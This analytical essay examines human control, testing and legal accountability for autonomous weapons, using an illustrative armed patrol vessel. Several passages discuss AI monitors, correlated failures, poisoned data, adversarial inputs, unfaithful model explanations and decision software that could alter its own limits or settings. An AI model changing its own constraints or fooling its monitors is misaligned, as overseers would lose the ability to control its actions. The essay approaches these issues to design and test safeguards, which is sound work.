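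In the patrol case, an operator might spend six months approving the vessel's advice not to fire on fishing boats, and every approval could be right. If the software then fails one night while a boat is approaching, she has to make a much harder decision without its advice, when she hasn't made a difficult one in months.

The argument is plausible, but Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements. They also accept that a commander who habitually ignores useful tools may lack prudence. Whether AI weakens judgement should therefore depend on how people use it. An operator who compares her reasoning with the software's could learn faster than one who works alone.

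In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took it away, and they carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. The participants seem to have learned a wrong rule from the AI, which is different from losing the ability to judge, and a short experiment can't reproduce a military career. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a person can simply take over when the machine fails. Unused skills can also fade, as some of the Patriot officers' skills had by 2003.

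### Which remedies would help?

Training is the remedy with the most direct evidence, although the West Point result shows only that a well-trained group made fewer mistakes. If people with a little knowledge of AI follow it most readily, as Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest, a short course might make operators more trusting without making them better at noticing errors. This is only a possibility, because the study compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through a course.

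Operators could also practise on recorded approaches in which the software is wrong. This would teach them what its mistakes look like and keep them used to disagreeing with it. A navy could insert a few simulated boats into an ordinary watch, provided that a simulated boat could never cause the weapon to fire.

It is hard to show a system's uncertainty without misleading operators. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random. The result shows that cadets pay attention to a system's stated record, so that record needs to be accurate. If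 the patrol vessel's display reads "tested, 95% accurate" but the tests took place in a different sea, it will mislead attentive operators more than inattentive ones.

More explanation doesn't always help either. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best prompt people to question the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A display for the patrol vessel might therefore show the camera image first, ask the operator for her own judgement, and only then show the software's. This would match the experiments, in which people committed to a judgement before seeing the advice, but it would use up some of her 80 seconds.

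A forced pause disables the approval button for a set time. With one boat, a 20-second pause would prevent a reflexive approval and leave the operator 60 seconds to act. With five boats, a separate pause for each would take 100 seconds, which is more than she has. A pause also doesn't ensure that she thinks, because she can just wait for the button to light up. Requiring her to name one fact that counts against firing would be a better use of the same 20 seconds.

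Giving each operator fewer targets attacks the problem more directly. So does any change that starts the judgement earlier. These are illustrative figures for the patrol case:

| Change | Seconds to judge one boat | Average seconds for each of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 16 |
| Add a second operator, who takes some of the boats | 80 | 32 |
| Hail the boats while confirming and relaying the data | 140 | 28 |
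| Detect boats at 10 km instead of 6 km | 280 | 56 |

Hailing early has almost no drawback except some calls to objects that turn out not to be boats. Better radar gives the operator the most time. Both changes improve human control more than a redesigned approval button would, without altering the vessel's weapon or the software that identifies targets.

The labour saved by military AI may not give people more time to judge each target. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Those figures don't measure how long anyone spent on a target. A force that saves an hour of analysis can give that hour to the person who decides or use it to attack more targets, and in a war the second choice will be tempting.

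Soldiers may not want to approve more of a machine's actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers in a virtual-reality mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several thought meaningful control was important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions, because of the workload. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. With so few participants and no weapons, the study is limited evidence, but it suggests a sensible division in which the patrol vessel can turn, track and hail without approval, and the operator saves her attention for the decision to fire.

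### Supervising a system that weighs values

The supervisor of a rule-based patrol vessel needs to know the conditions in its rules, whether the sensors have measured them correctly, and which innocent boats might meet them. She can check a detected boat's speed, heading, distance and silence in a few seconds. She still has to judge whether the rule suits that boat, but she can see exactly what the rule is.

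A values-based system would require her to understand more. Suppose the screen shows an expected loss of 2 for firing and 5 for holding fire, as in the earlier calculation with a 50% chance that the boat is hostile. To disagree sensibly, she would need to know:

- where the 50% came from, and whether it is a real probability or an uncorrected detector score;
- how much weight the commander gave to a civilian death, and what situation the commander had in mind;
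- how small a change would reverse the recommendation;
- which actions and harms the software left out.

The display could help with the third item by showing when holding fire becomes the better choice. In this example, it does so if a civilian death counts more than 2.5 times as much as a death on the ship, or if the chance that the boat is hostile falls below 29%. An operator who thinks the chance is nearer 20% can then see that her doubt is enough to favour holding fire. She might work that out in 80 seconds, but probably not in 16.

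The operator couldn't reconsider the weights in that time. The commander would have to control them beforehand, while she would look for facts that make them unsuitable, such as a child in the boat or a ceasefire announced an hour ago. The commander would have to tell her the reasoning behind the weights as well as the numbers, or she wouldn't recognise a case that the commander had never considered.

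Some critics think this arrangement can't be meaningful human control, because the machine would be making a moral decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues set out the opposing view that if every value in the machine's model comes from people, its decisions might be indirectly under human control, and that this might be the only kind of control available for very capable machines in complex situations. They add that such systems would need even more thorough evaluation than others. A values-based system might do better on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, since it could respond to more of the commander's reasons than four fixed conditions can, but it might do worse on their tracing condition, because fewer people would understand how it reached a particular answer.

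Van Diggelen and colleagues also describe a more modest use of moral reasoning, in which the machine only recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and passes it to a person. The patrol vessel could handle empty boats and drifting debris by itself and alert the operator whenever people might be aboard. This would save her time, but she would never see the cases the software wrongly classed as unimportant. Engineers would have to measure how often the software made this mistake.

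Her authority would also be less clear with a values-based vessel. If she overrides a rule-based vessel because the boat is a rescue launch, she is correcting a mistake the commander would want corrected, but if she thinks a fisherman's life should count for more than a values-based vessel allows, overriding it replaces the commander's values with her own. The log might look the same in both cases, so she would need to record her reason, and the navy would have to decide before the patrol whether she may refuse because she disagrees with the commander's values.

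## What must design and testing show before such a system is used?

An operator with 80 seconds to judge a boat can't also check whether the stop button works or whether the patrol vessel is still inside its permitted area. Before the vessel leaves harbour, engineers have to establish that the button works and that the vessel will stay inside that area. On a crewed ship, sailors notice and correct many faults that testers missed. Without a crew, testers have to catch more of these faults themselves, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the resulting challenges as novel.

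Seven technical requirements, from stated operating limits to usable logs, apply to the patrol vessel whatever method it uses to make decisions. The amount of testing it needs depends heavily on that method.

### Operating limits

Operating limits are the area, time, target types and conditions within which engineers have tested a system and a commander may use it. For the patrol vessel, they might be a square 20 km on each side, the hours from 20:00 to 06:00, waves under 1.5 metres, visibility of at least 3 km and no more than five boats at once (illustrative figures). If any of these conditions no longer holds, the vessel is no longer permitted to fire.

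Testers can check this by taking the vessel up to each limit and past it. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance for American weapons programmes, calls for tests that reach at least the limits of the expected missions and, for some systems, go beyond normal operating limits. Testers should also test several limits at once, because a camera that can handle darkness or high waves alone may not handle both together.

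Limits often fail because the system can't detect that it has crossed one. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, a vessel may leave its permitted area while its software still places it inside. A limit such as "never fire near fishing boats" works only if the software can recognise fishing boats. Each limit therefore needs a sensor that can detect a breach and a rule for what the vessel does if that sensor fails.

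### Deferring to a person

Calibrated scores help only if the vessel has a rule for acting on them. Suppose, for illustration, the software would decide wrongly in 40 of 1,000 recorded encounters. A deferral rule sends the 200 least certain encounters to an operator, including 36 of those 40. The software then makes 4 mistakes in the 800 encounters it keeps, so its error rate falls from 4% to 0.5%. Testers need to report both the remaining mistakes and the number of deferrals, because a rule that defers every encounter would eliminate the software's mistakes but save the operator no work.

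*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes search-and-rescue drones with such a rule. When a drone finds an object, such as a hat in a lake, a language model rates how relevant it is to the missing person and how certain that interpretation is. The drone then ignores the object, changes its search, asks the other drones for help or passes the decision to an operator. For example, a person has to approve a plan to fly into prohibited airspace.

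The design converts ratings of "high", "medium" and "low" into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The researchers chose these numbers rather than deriving them from measured frequencies. Before an armed vessel used a similar scale to decide when to ask for help, testers would have to measure how often each rating was right.

Deferral rules fail most dangerously on unfamiliar objects. If the detector confidently labels a jet ski as a motor boat, the system won't refer it to the operator. The search drones partly address this by marking objects that look out of place as "unknown". Testers can check this safeguard with objects that developers left out of the training data. They should also test busy periods, because an operator who can easily handle 200 deferred boats over several months might not handle 20 in an hour.

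### An independent monitor

An independent monitor is a separate program that checks each proposed action and can block it. It should be much simpler than the software it checks. The patrol vessel's monitor might check that the vessel is inside its area, that the operator's approval is still valid and that the boat is still approaching. If any check failed, it would block the shot.

The monitor, like an operator's second look at an alarm, is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the main software. Suppose, again for illustration, that the main software wrongly tries to fire in 1 encounter in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 20 of those mistakes. The vessel then attacks the wrong boat once in 2,000 encounters. But if half of the mistakes come from a faulty camera that misleads both programs, the monitor can't catch that half, and the rate rises to about 1 in 190. A shared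 training set could have the same effect. In the search-and-rescue design, "advocates" built on a language model review each plan for ethical, safety and regulatory problems. If the same model writes and reviews a plan, it may overlook the same problem twice.

Engineers can test a monitor by making the main software request thousands of shots that it should never request, and counting how many the monitor allows. They also have to count the legitimate shots that the monitor blocks, since blocking one can get people on the supply ship killed. They should also crash the monitor and confirm that the gun can't fire without it.

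### Losing the link and stopping the system

A vessel that loses its communications link needs a safe default, such as holding fire, keeping away from other boats and returning to a meeting point. The Department of Defense's directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but it doesn't specify a default for a lost link.

Testers should cut the link at every stage of an encounter, including the moment between the operator's approval and the shot. They should also delay its messages and, separately, block it in one direction, because a partly working link can be more dangerous than none. For example, an operator might approve a shot at 190 seconds, but the message might not arrive until 210, after the boat has turned away. If approvals expire after 5 seconds, the late message has no effect.

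A stop order faces similar delays. The directive requires clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, add that a person must be able to intervene immediately, and that warnings must come early enough for someone to act on them. Testers should therefore report the slowest stops as well as the average. If a stop takes 1 second on average but 15 seconds in one trial out of 100 (again illustrative), the vessel might fire well after the operator has ordered it not to. Testers should also identify the last moment at which a stop order can still prevent a shot, because a shell cannot be recalled after it is fired.

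The most basic way a stop order can fail is by going to the same computer that has frozen, so the gun needs a separate cut-off, like the keyed switch on Aegis ships. The operator should be able to disable the gun without disabling the steering, or the vessel could drift into a shipping lane. The vessel also has to verify who sent the order, since an enemy may try to send one.

### Protecting the mission settings

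The mission settings include the patrol area, the permitted targets and any weights the commander has chosen. The decision software should be able to read these settings but not change them. The commander can sign the settings with a cryptographic key, and the monitor can block every shot if the signature no longer matches them.

The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, which mainly keep out unauthorised people. The vessel's own software could also change a setting, either through a bug or because its developers let it adjust its thresholds as it learned. Engineers can test the protection against such changes by having the decision software try to change every setting and checking that each attempt fails and raises an alarm.

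The software must be unable to change the system's limits or any input they rely on, such as the clock or the position estimate. Otherwise, a vessel that may fire only until 06:00 could go on firing if its software reset the clock.

### Logs that allow reconstruction

Annett and Giordano call for a continuous archive of what the system did, the sequence of its decisions and what operators entered. For the patrol vessel, that means keeping the sensor data, the software version, the settings, every score, the state of the link and a copy of what the operator saw.

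A good test of the log is to give it to investigators who did not watch the trial. They should be able to work out what happened. Running the recorded data through the same software version should also produce the same decision. A log that contains only outputs fails, because nobody can tell from it whether a score of 0.9 came from a bad image or a bad model.

If the vessel's clock and the operator's differ by 5 seconds, investigators may not know whether she pressed stop before or after the shot. The vessel should send copies of its logs whenever it has a link, because the originals can sink with it. The logs should also cover the boats it did not fire on, because nobody can calculate an error rate without those records.

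### What do 300 clean trials prove?

A commander also needs to know how often the whole system will attack the wrong boat, and good results for its parts don't show this. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with performance in operations. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists human-machine teaming and emergent behaviour (unexpected behaviour that arises when components interact) among the areas developers should test to avoid costly rework.

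Suppose the system wrongly engages in a fraction r of encounters. The probability of no wrongful engagement in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this probability to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, r is about 1%. A vessel that really did attack the wrong boat in 1% of encounters would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. A clean record therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Stronger claims quickly become expensive (the pace of 10 trials a day is illustrative):

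| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Time at 10 trials a day | Average wrongful attacks the claim allows per 10,000 harmless boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | 1 month | Up to 100 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 10 months | Up to 10 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 8 years | Up to 1 |

One mistake in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the mistake rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further mistakes, to claim a rate below 1%. If the engineers fix the fault instead, they have changed the system, and the count should start again.

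The last column assumes that every trial involved a harmless boat. Testers also need trials with attackers, because a vessel that never fires would have a perfect record against harmless boats. The directive's definition of failure likewise calls for unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It gives no number for "acceptable", so somebody has to choose one before the tests begin.

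The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If testers replay 30 recorded approaches ten times each, they have 300 results but little more than 30 trials' worth of evidence, and 30 trials without an error support only a claim that the error rate is below about 10%. The calculation also applies separately to each operating condition. If 270 of the 300 trials took place by day and 30 at night, an error-free record supports a limit of about 1% by day but only about 10% at night, when the vessel is supposed to be on guard.

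Developers can spoil a test by preparing for it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The test data must also include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs.

### Simulation and its realism

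A simulator could run 30,000 approaches overnight. It can also stage encounters that would be too rare or dangerous to test at sea, such as five boats approaching in a storm while the radar fails. Engineers can repeat each encounter with one detail changed to help find out why the vessel fired.

But 30,000 clean simulated trials support a claim only about the simulator. Suppose it leaves out the glare of a low sun, which makes the real vessel attack the wrong boat once in 200 encounters. The true rate is then 50 times the limit that the simulated trials seemed to establish. A follow-up test of 300 trials at sea would have a 22% chance of missing the problem, because 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22. (The rate is illustrative.)

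The manual therefore requires testers to verify, validate and accredit their simulations, focusing on how accurately they represent the system's performance and its environment. Testers could, for example, use a simulation to predict the results of each sea trial before it takes place. They would compare the predicted and actual results for how far away the camera detects a boat and the scores it gives, as well as for the final decisions. Wrongful shots are too rare to reveal much, and differences in detection distance or scores should appear much sooner.

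A simulator that predicts ordinary encounters well may still be wrong about storms and radar failures, because there is little real data on them to check it against. Simulation is better at finding faults than at showing that none remain, because when it finds a fault, engineers can try to reproduce it at sea.

### An enemy who chooses the trials

Random trials estimate how often a system fails in ordinary traffic, but an enemy doesn't choose encounters at random. Suppose the vessel mistakes a harmless boat for an attacker only when the boat's deck has a certain bright pattern and the sun is low, which happens once in 100,000 encounters. The vessel would have a 74% chance of completing 30,000 random trials without a mistake. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on fishing boats and cause a wrongful attack every evening.

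The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries" that take realistic countermeasures. The manual adds attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to fool it. Testers can hire a red team to try to defeat the system, then report how much time and information the team had. If the team fails after 40 hours, a fault is probably hard to find in that time, but an enemy may have months and a captured vessel to study. Nobody can convert the team's result into an error rate.

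MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, under which the Pentagon will use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which autonomous systems to expand. Combat tests systems against enemies who adapt, and it reveals faults that no test range would, but by the time it reveals a wrongful attack, someone has already been harmed. Combat results can also make a system look safer than it is, because hits on targets are easier to count than mistaken attacks that nobody investigated, such as one on a fishing boat.

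The testing rules may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing.

### What each way of deciding adds

The seven requirements and the arithmetic apply to every version of the patrol vessel. Each method also needs evidence of its own:

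| Way of deciding | What testers must add | In the patrol case | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Coverage of every rule, combination of conditions and change of state | All 16 combinations of the four conditions for firing | A rule that works as written but also fits a rescue launch |
| Learned detection | Error rates for each condition | Separate rates for night, rain, high waves and unfamiliar boats | A condition that nobody thought to measure |
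| Values | Validation of the weights | Whether the commander accepts the vessel's choices in new cases | A kind of harm that nobody put in the formula |
| Strategic reasoning | Behaviour against unfamiliar opponents | How far encounters escalate with crews whose tactics are new to the system | An opponent who learns the vessel's policy during the patrol |

The later methods rely on the earlier ones, so they require the earlier evidence as well. Testers of a vessel that weighs values need the evidence in the first three rows, and if the vessel also reasons strategically, they need the evidence in all four.

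Rules are the easiest to cover, but only while there are few of them. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, testing every combination becomes impractical. Testers can instead check every pair of conditions, which takes as few as 8 well-chosen tests because each test covers 190 pairs. This finds faults that two conditions cause together, but it could miss the fault in the patrol rule, under which the system attacks the rescue launch only when all four conditions are true.

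Testers need to validate the weights on cases that the commander didn't use to set them. If she disagrees with the vessel's decisions in 10 of 50 new cases, either the weights are wrong or the formula leaves out something that matters to her. Testers should also vary each weight slightly. A decision that reverses when the civilian weight moves from 5 to 4.8 is too sensitive to the weights to leave to the vessel.

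Strategic reasoning is the hardest ability to test with enough trials. Testers can learn a lot about one new opponent from 300 games against it, but those games count as only one trial of how the system handles new opponents in general. To support a claim that the failure rate against unfamiliar opponents is below 1%, testers would need about 300 different opponents of the kinds the system will actually meet, and no navy can list those in advance.

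Official test procedures are least developed for reinforcement learning and generative AI. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to these other methods until test procedures mature. It therefore excludes the agents that flew practice fights in the X-62A and the language models that play national leaders in war games. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

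### When does an update require retesting?

Test results apply only to the version tested. Under the directive, any change after the first operational tests requires further testing to show that critical safety features still work. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. If the designers gave the patrol vessel a fifth state, Follow, for boats that turn away at the warning, they would have to test every way into and out of it, especially any direct route to Engage.

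A correction to the display may require only rerunning the recorded encounters and checking that operators can still read it. A retrained detector needs new error rates because, according to the manual, even training on the same data can produce a different model each time. Compressing a model also counts as a change, since Llama 3.2 3B's legal compliance fell sharply after compression. New weights don't alter the detector, but they change which boats the vessel fires on, so the count of clean trials starts again.

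In wartime, there may not be time to test every update this way before installing it. The directive requires engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon's algorithms rapidly, and an enemy may change tactics every week, while 300 sea trials take a month. A sensible compromise is to let the new version track and hail boats immediately, but not fire until it has passed its tests. If it caused problems, the crew could go back to the previous version. Under the manual, testers should support this option.

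AI now writes some software updates. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records help show which tests an update has made obsolete.

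A system can need retesting even if its software has not changed. If a new ferry route opens near the supply ship, the mix of boats changes and the old error rates may no longer hold. The manual requires testers to make it possible to detect such drift promptly, but someone still has to monitor the system. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, three of 10 officials building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

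### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. A language model can write an explanation of its decision, but that explanation is another output of the model, not a record of how the model reached the decision.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues asked a language model twice, in the same words, whether a bicycle in an artificial image was relevant to the search for a missing cyclist. The cyclist's bicycle was red, and the one in the image was blue and black and damaged. One answer was yes, because the damage suggested an accident. The other was no, because the colour and the tyres did not match. The damage and the colour were visible both times, so neither reason explains why the model gave one answer rather than the other.

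Engineers can test a model's explanation by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the patrol vessel's model generates the explanation that it held fire because a man in the boat was waving. Engineers can run the encounter 100 times with the original images and 100 times with the waving edited out. If the vessel holds fire about equally often in both sets, the waving had little influence on the decision, even if the explanation sounded convincing.

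## What does the law of war require, and who answers for a wrongful attack?

The law of war places duties on the people who plan or decide on each attack. Even if a test report shows that the patrol vessel attacks the wrong boat less than once in 1,000 encounters, that doesn't make any particular attack lawful.

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its articles matter most here:

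- **Article 50** defines civilians. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one.
- **Article 51** forbids attacks on civilians, attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, and attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- **Article 57** requires attackers to verify their targets, choose methods that minimise civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

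### Which states and which waters do the rules cover?

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several of the states that develop or use the weapons described so far are therefore not parties to the treaty.

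Customary law still binds them. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it and accept it as law. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that distinction and proportionality bind the United States in this way. Sari writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the duty to verify targets is also customary.

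The patrol case is more complicated because the Protocol's detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land and leave most of the law of naval warfare unchanged. For operations at sea, article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, and customary law imposes the duties of distinction and proportionality. The Protocol's wording is still a useful guide to what those duties mean for the patrol boat.

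All of this applies only in armed conflict. In peacetime the vessel would be doing police work. Human rights law allows force in police work only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, as the International Committee of the Red Cross notes in an August working paper (ICRC (2026)).

### Is the boat a lawful target?

The law separates two questions that the expected-loss formula combines. The first is whether the boat is a military target. The second, which matters only if it is, is whether the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. If the four people aboard are fishermen, the attack would target civilians directly rather than harm them as a side effect, and the ten lives at risk on the supply ship can't justify that.

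The Protocol sets no percentage for how much doubt rules out an attack. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), first published in late 2025, there must be enough indicators to warrant an attack in the particular situation. Trumbull agrees that the law does not require certainty. But the attacker must find evidence that the boat is hostile, and the patrol vessel's four-condition rule reverses this burden by counting a missing radio reply against the crew. An anomaly alarm that is right 8% of the time is clearly not enough evidence either.

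Better sensors would not remove all of the doubt, because legal status can depend on intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whatever his motive. If he wants to sell the weapons, he keeps his protection, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does so.

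Attackers who pose as fishermen to kill commit perfidy, which violates the law of war. This makes the operator's decision harder, but real fishermen do not lose their protection because of it.

The law protects enemy fighters from attack once they clearly surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. States disagree on what counts as a surrender. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among those that treat a white flag as a surrender, and the United States and Canada among those that treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it. In KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds warns that autonomous weapons can't understand such signals as a person can.

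Using weapons that miss these signals could violate another old rule, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks the danger is greatest with swarms, because many drones might strike the same wounded people one after another. In the patrol case, the vessel's first burst may leave the boat stopped with injured attackers aboard. The law does not allow the vessel to fire again just because the boat is still inside the warning line. The Second Geneva Convention also requires the parties to do everything possible after an engagement to collect the wounded and shipwrecked, so a navy that sends out an uncrewed vessel needs a plan for rescuing them.

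### Can software judge proportionality?

Suppose the operator knows that three of the people aboard are attackers with explosives and the fourth is a fisherman they have taken hostage. The boat is a lawful target, and she has to judge whether the fisherman's death would be excessive compared with protecting the ship and the ten people at risk. Many commanders would say it was not. Now suppose there is one attacker, who only wants to photograph the ship, and three hostages. Killing three civilians to prevent some photographs would plainly be excessive. (Both versions are invented.)

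Software could help in both cases by counting the people and estimating who would survive. It would still need a way to compare lives with explosives or photographs, and the law provides no formula for doing so.

There is wide agreement that people cannot pass their legal duty to a machine. The ICRC and Trumbull both say so, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a similar American position, under which people keep full responsibility for lethal decisions. The dispute is over which tasks a machine may perform for the person who has the duty. The ICRC accepts the use of machines for some technical tasks but says people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Omand would let the machine make the comparison too, using weights the commander sets.

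In setting up that comparison, the commander could order the vessel never to fire if a civilian may be aboard the target or within 200 metres of it. This excludes the cases in which proportionality is hard to judge, so the machine only has to detect them. If she instead tells it to accept one civilian death for every five lives saved, it will apply that ratio to cases that nobody has judged. The order never to fire is much easier to defend legally, although it leaves the ship exposed to attackers who bring a hostage.

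A limit above zero on expected civilian deaths could allow unlawful attacks. One expected death might be acceptable when the boat is carrying explosives, but not when it has run out of fuel and is drifting away. A lawful limit would have to specify the military advantage as well as the harm.

The law also limits when a commander may count the military advantage of several strikes together. The ICRC gives the example of a group of loitering munitions sent against the radars of one air-defence system, where the advantage of each strike can be assessed as part of the larger attack. Boats that happen to arrive on the same night are not connected in this way, so a commander can't justify a fisherman's death at midnight by pointing to attackers whom the vessel stopped at 03:00.

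### May a commander judge in advance?

The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. At that moment, the user must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only in places without civilians, under strict limits on area and time, and against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An ordinary motor boat becomes a military target only through its use or intended use, so the patrol vessel could not fire on one autonomously under these limits.

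Trumbull also wants limits but accepts more uncertainty. He imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Using it on a school day would be hard to justify. He suggests a commander could fly it at night, when buses are usually empty, keep it at least 500 feet from schools, and choose a smaller munition. She still wouldn't know which vehicle it would hit, but she could be reasonably confident about the consequences.

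The exclusion zones would reduce the number of buses the drone attacks. With illustrative numbers of buses, if it passed 20 by day, it would attack two on average, and if the zones meant it passed only one at night, the average would fall to 0.1. Operating at night without the zones would reduce only the likely number of people in the buses attacked. An empty school bus is still a civilian object, and in a war, a bus on the road at night may be full of people fleeing. The ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike.

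Both sides therefore allow some judgement to be made in advance, but differ over how much error may remain. Trumbull's reading of current law has the advantage that the law generally judges attackers by what was reasonable at the time. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing rules, which is one reason it wants a treaty.

Sari has a more basic objection to making every legal judgement at activation. He divides target verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and picking out the individual person or object. The duty to verify applies to the actual person or object under attack, so he concludes that nobody can fully fulfil it before the weapon has found that target. The evening before, the patrol commander can test the camera and define what would make a boat hostile, but she can't gather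 information about a boat that hasn't arrived. She can't finish assessing proportionality either, because that question only arises once there is a military target.

If Sari is right, either a person must stay available after activation or the machine must do some of the verification. His objection matters most in cases like the patrol boat, where the commander's description leaves out the important facts. It matters less for missile defence, where a supersonic object skimming the waves is almost certainly a missile.

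### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57's duty to cancel also limits how much a commander can decide in advance. If the fishermen hold up a child at 190 seconds, whoever can stop the shot must stop it. The ICRC concludes that instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions by themselves. It wants people to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is impossible, it wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon.

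The law requires most precautions only when they are feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Asking the operator is clearly feasible when the link works and there are 80 seconds to judge one boat, but it may not be when a supersonic missile is seconds away. The law could therefore require a person to check the boat but not the missile, even if the same ship faced both.

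The ICRC rejects the excuse that human checks were infeasible because a force bought weapons too fast for them. If another available weapon would have let a person intervene or warn civilians, the attacker may have to use that one instead.

### Would preset weights satisfy a reasonable commander?

Courts judge proportionality by what the attacker could reasonably have expected, not by what happened. In its *Galić* judgment, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

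Weights can go out of date, as with the garrison that surrendered overnight. Such weights might meet this standard when the commander enters them but fail it when the vessel fires, because a reasonable commander would take the new information into account. Weights are easiest to defend if they apply for only a few hours, in a small area, to a target whose importance can't change much.

The standard also allows for reasonable disagreement, so the vessel wouldn't have to match any single commander's decisions. A navy could show ten experienced commanders and their lawyers the vessel's decisions in 50 new cases, and ask whether a reasonable commander could have made each one.

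Passing such a test might still not satisfy the law. Well-chosen weights could be sufficient in a narrow set of cases if the law requires only that the decision be reasonable, but not if it requires a person to have considered the particular attack. Article 57 places the duty on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests that the duty falls on people, but it does not specify how far in advance they may make the assessment.

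### How the duties apply to each way of deciding

| Way of deciding | Distinction | Proportionality | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Silence or speed can wrongly count as proof of hostility | A person has to judge it when writing or activating the rule | Designers can add hails, warnings and pauses |
| Learned detection | A score is useful evidence only if testers have calibrated it for these waters | The software can count people but not judge what is excessive | A better camera may be a feasible precaution |
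| Values | The formula must not trade doubt about a target for military gain | The weights may be out of date | The options must include waiting and warning |
| Strategic reasoning | A frightened crew's reaction may look hostile | Predicted effects on the enemy may be too speculative to count | Warnings fit this method well |

Strategic reasoning raises legal problems that the other methods mostly avoid. One is that a system might decide that killing a hostage is worthwhile because it would deter attacks next month. The military advantage from an attack has to be concrete and direct, which the ICRC says excludes hypothetical gains.

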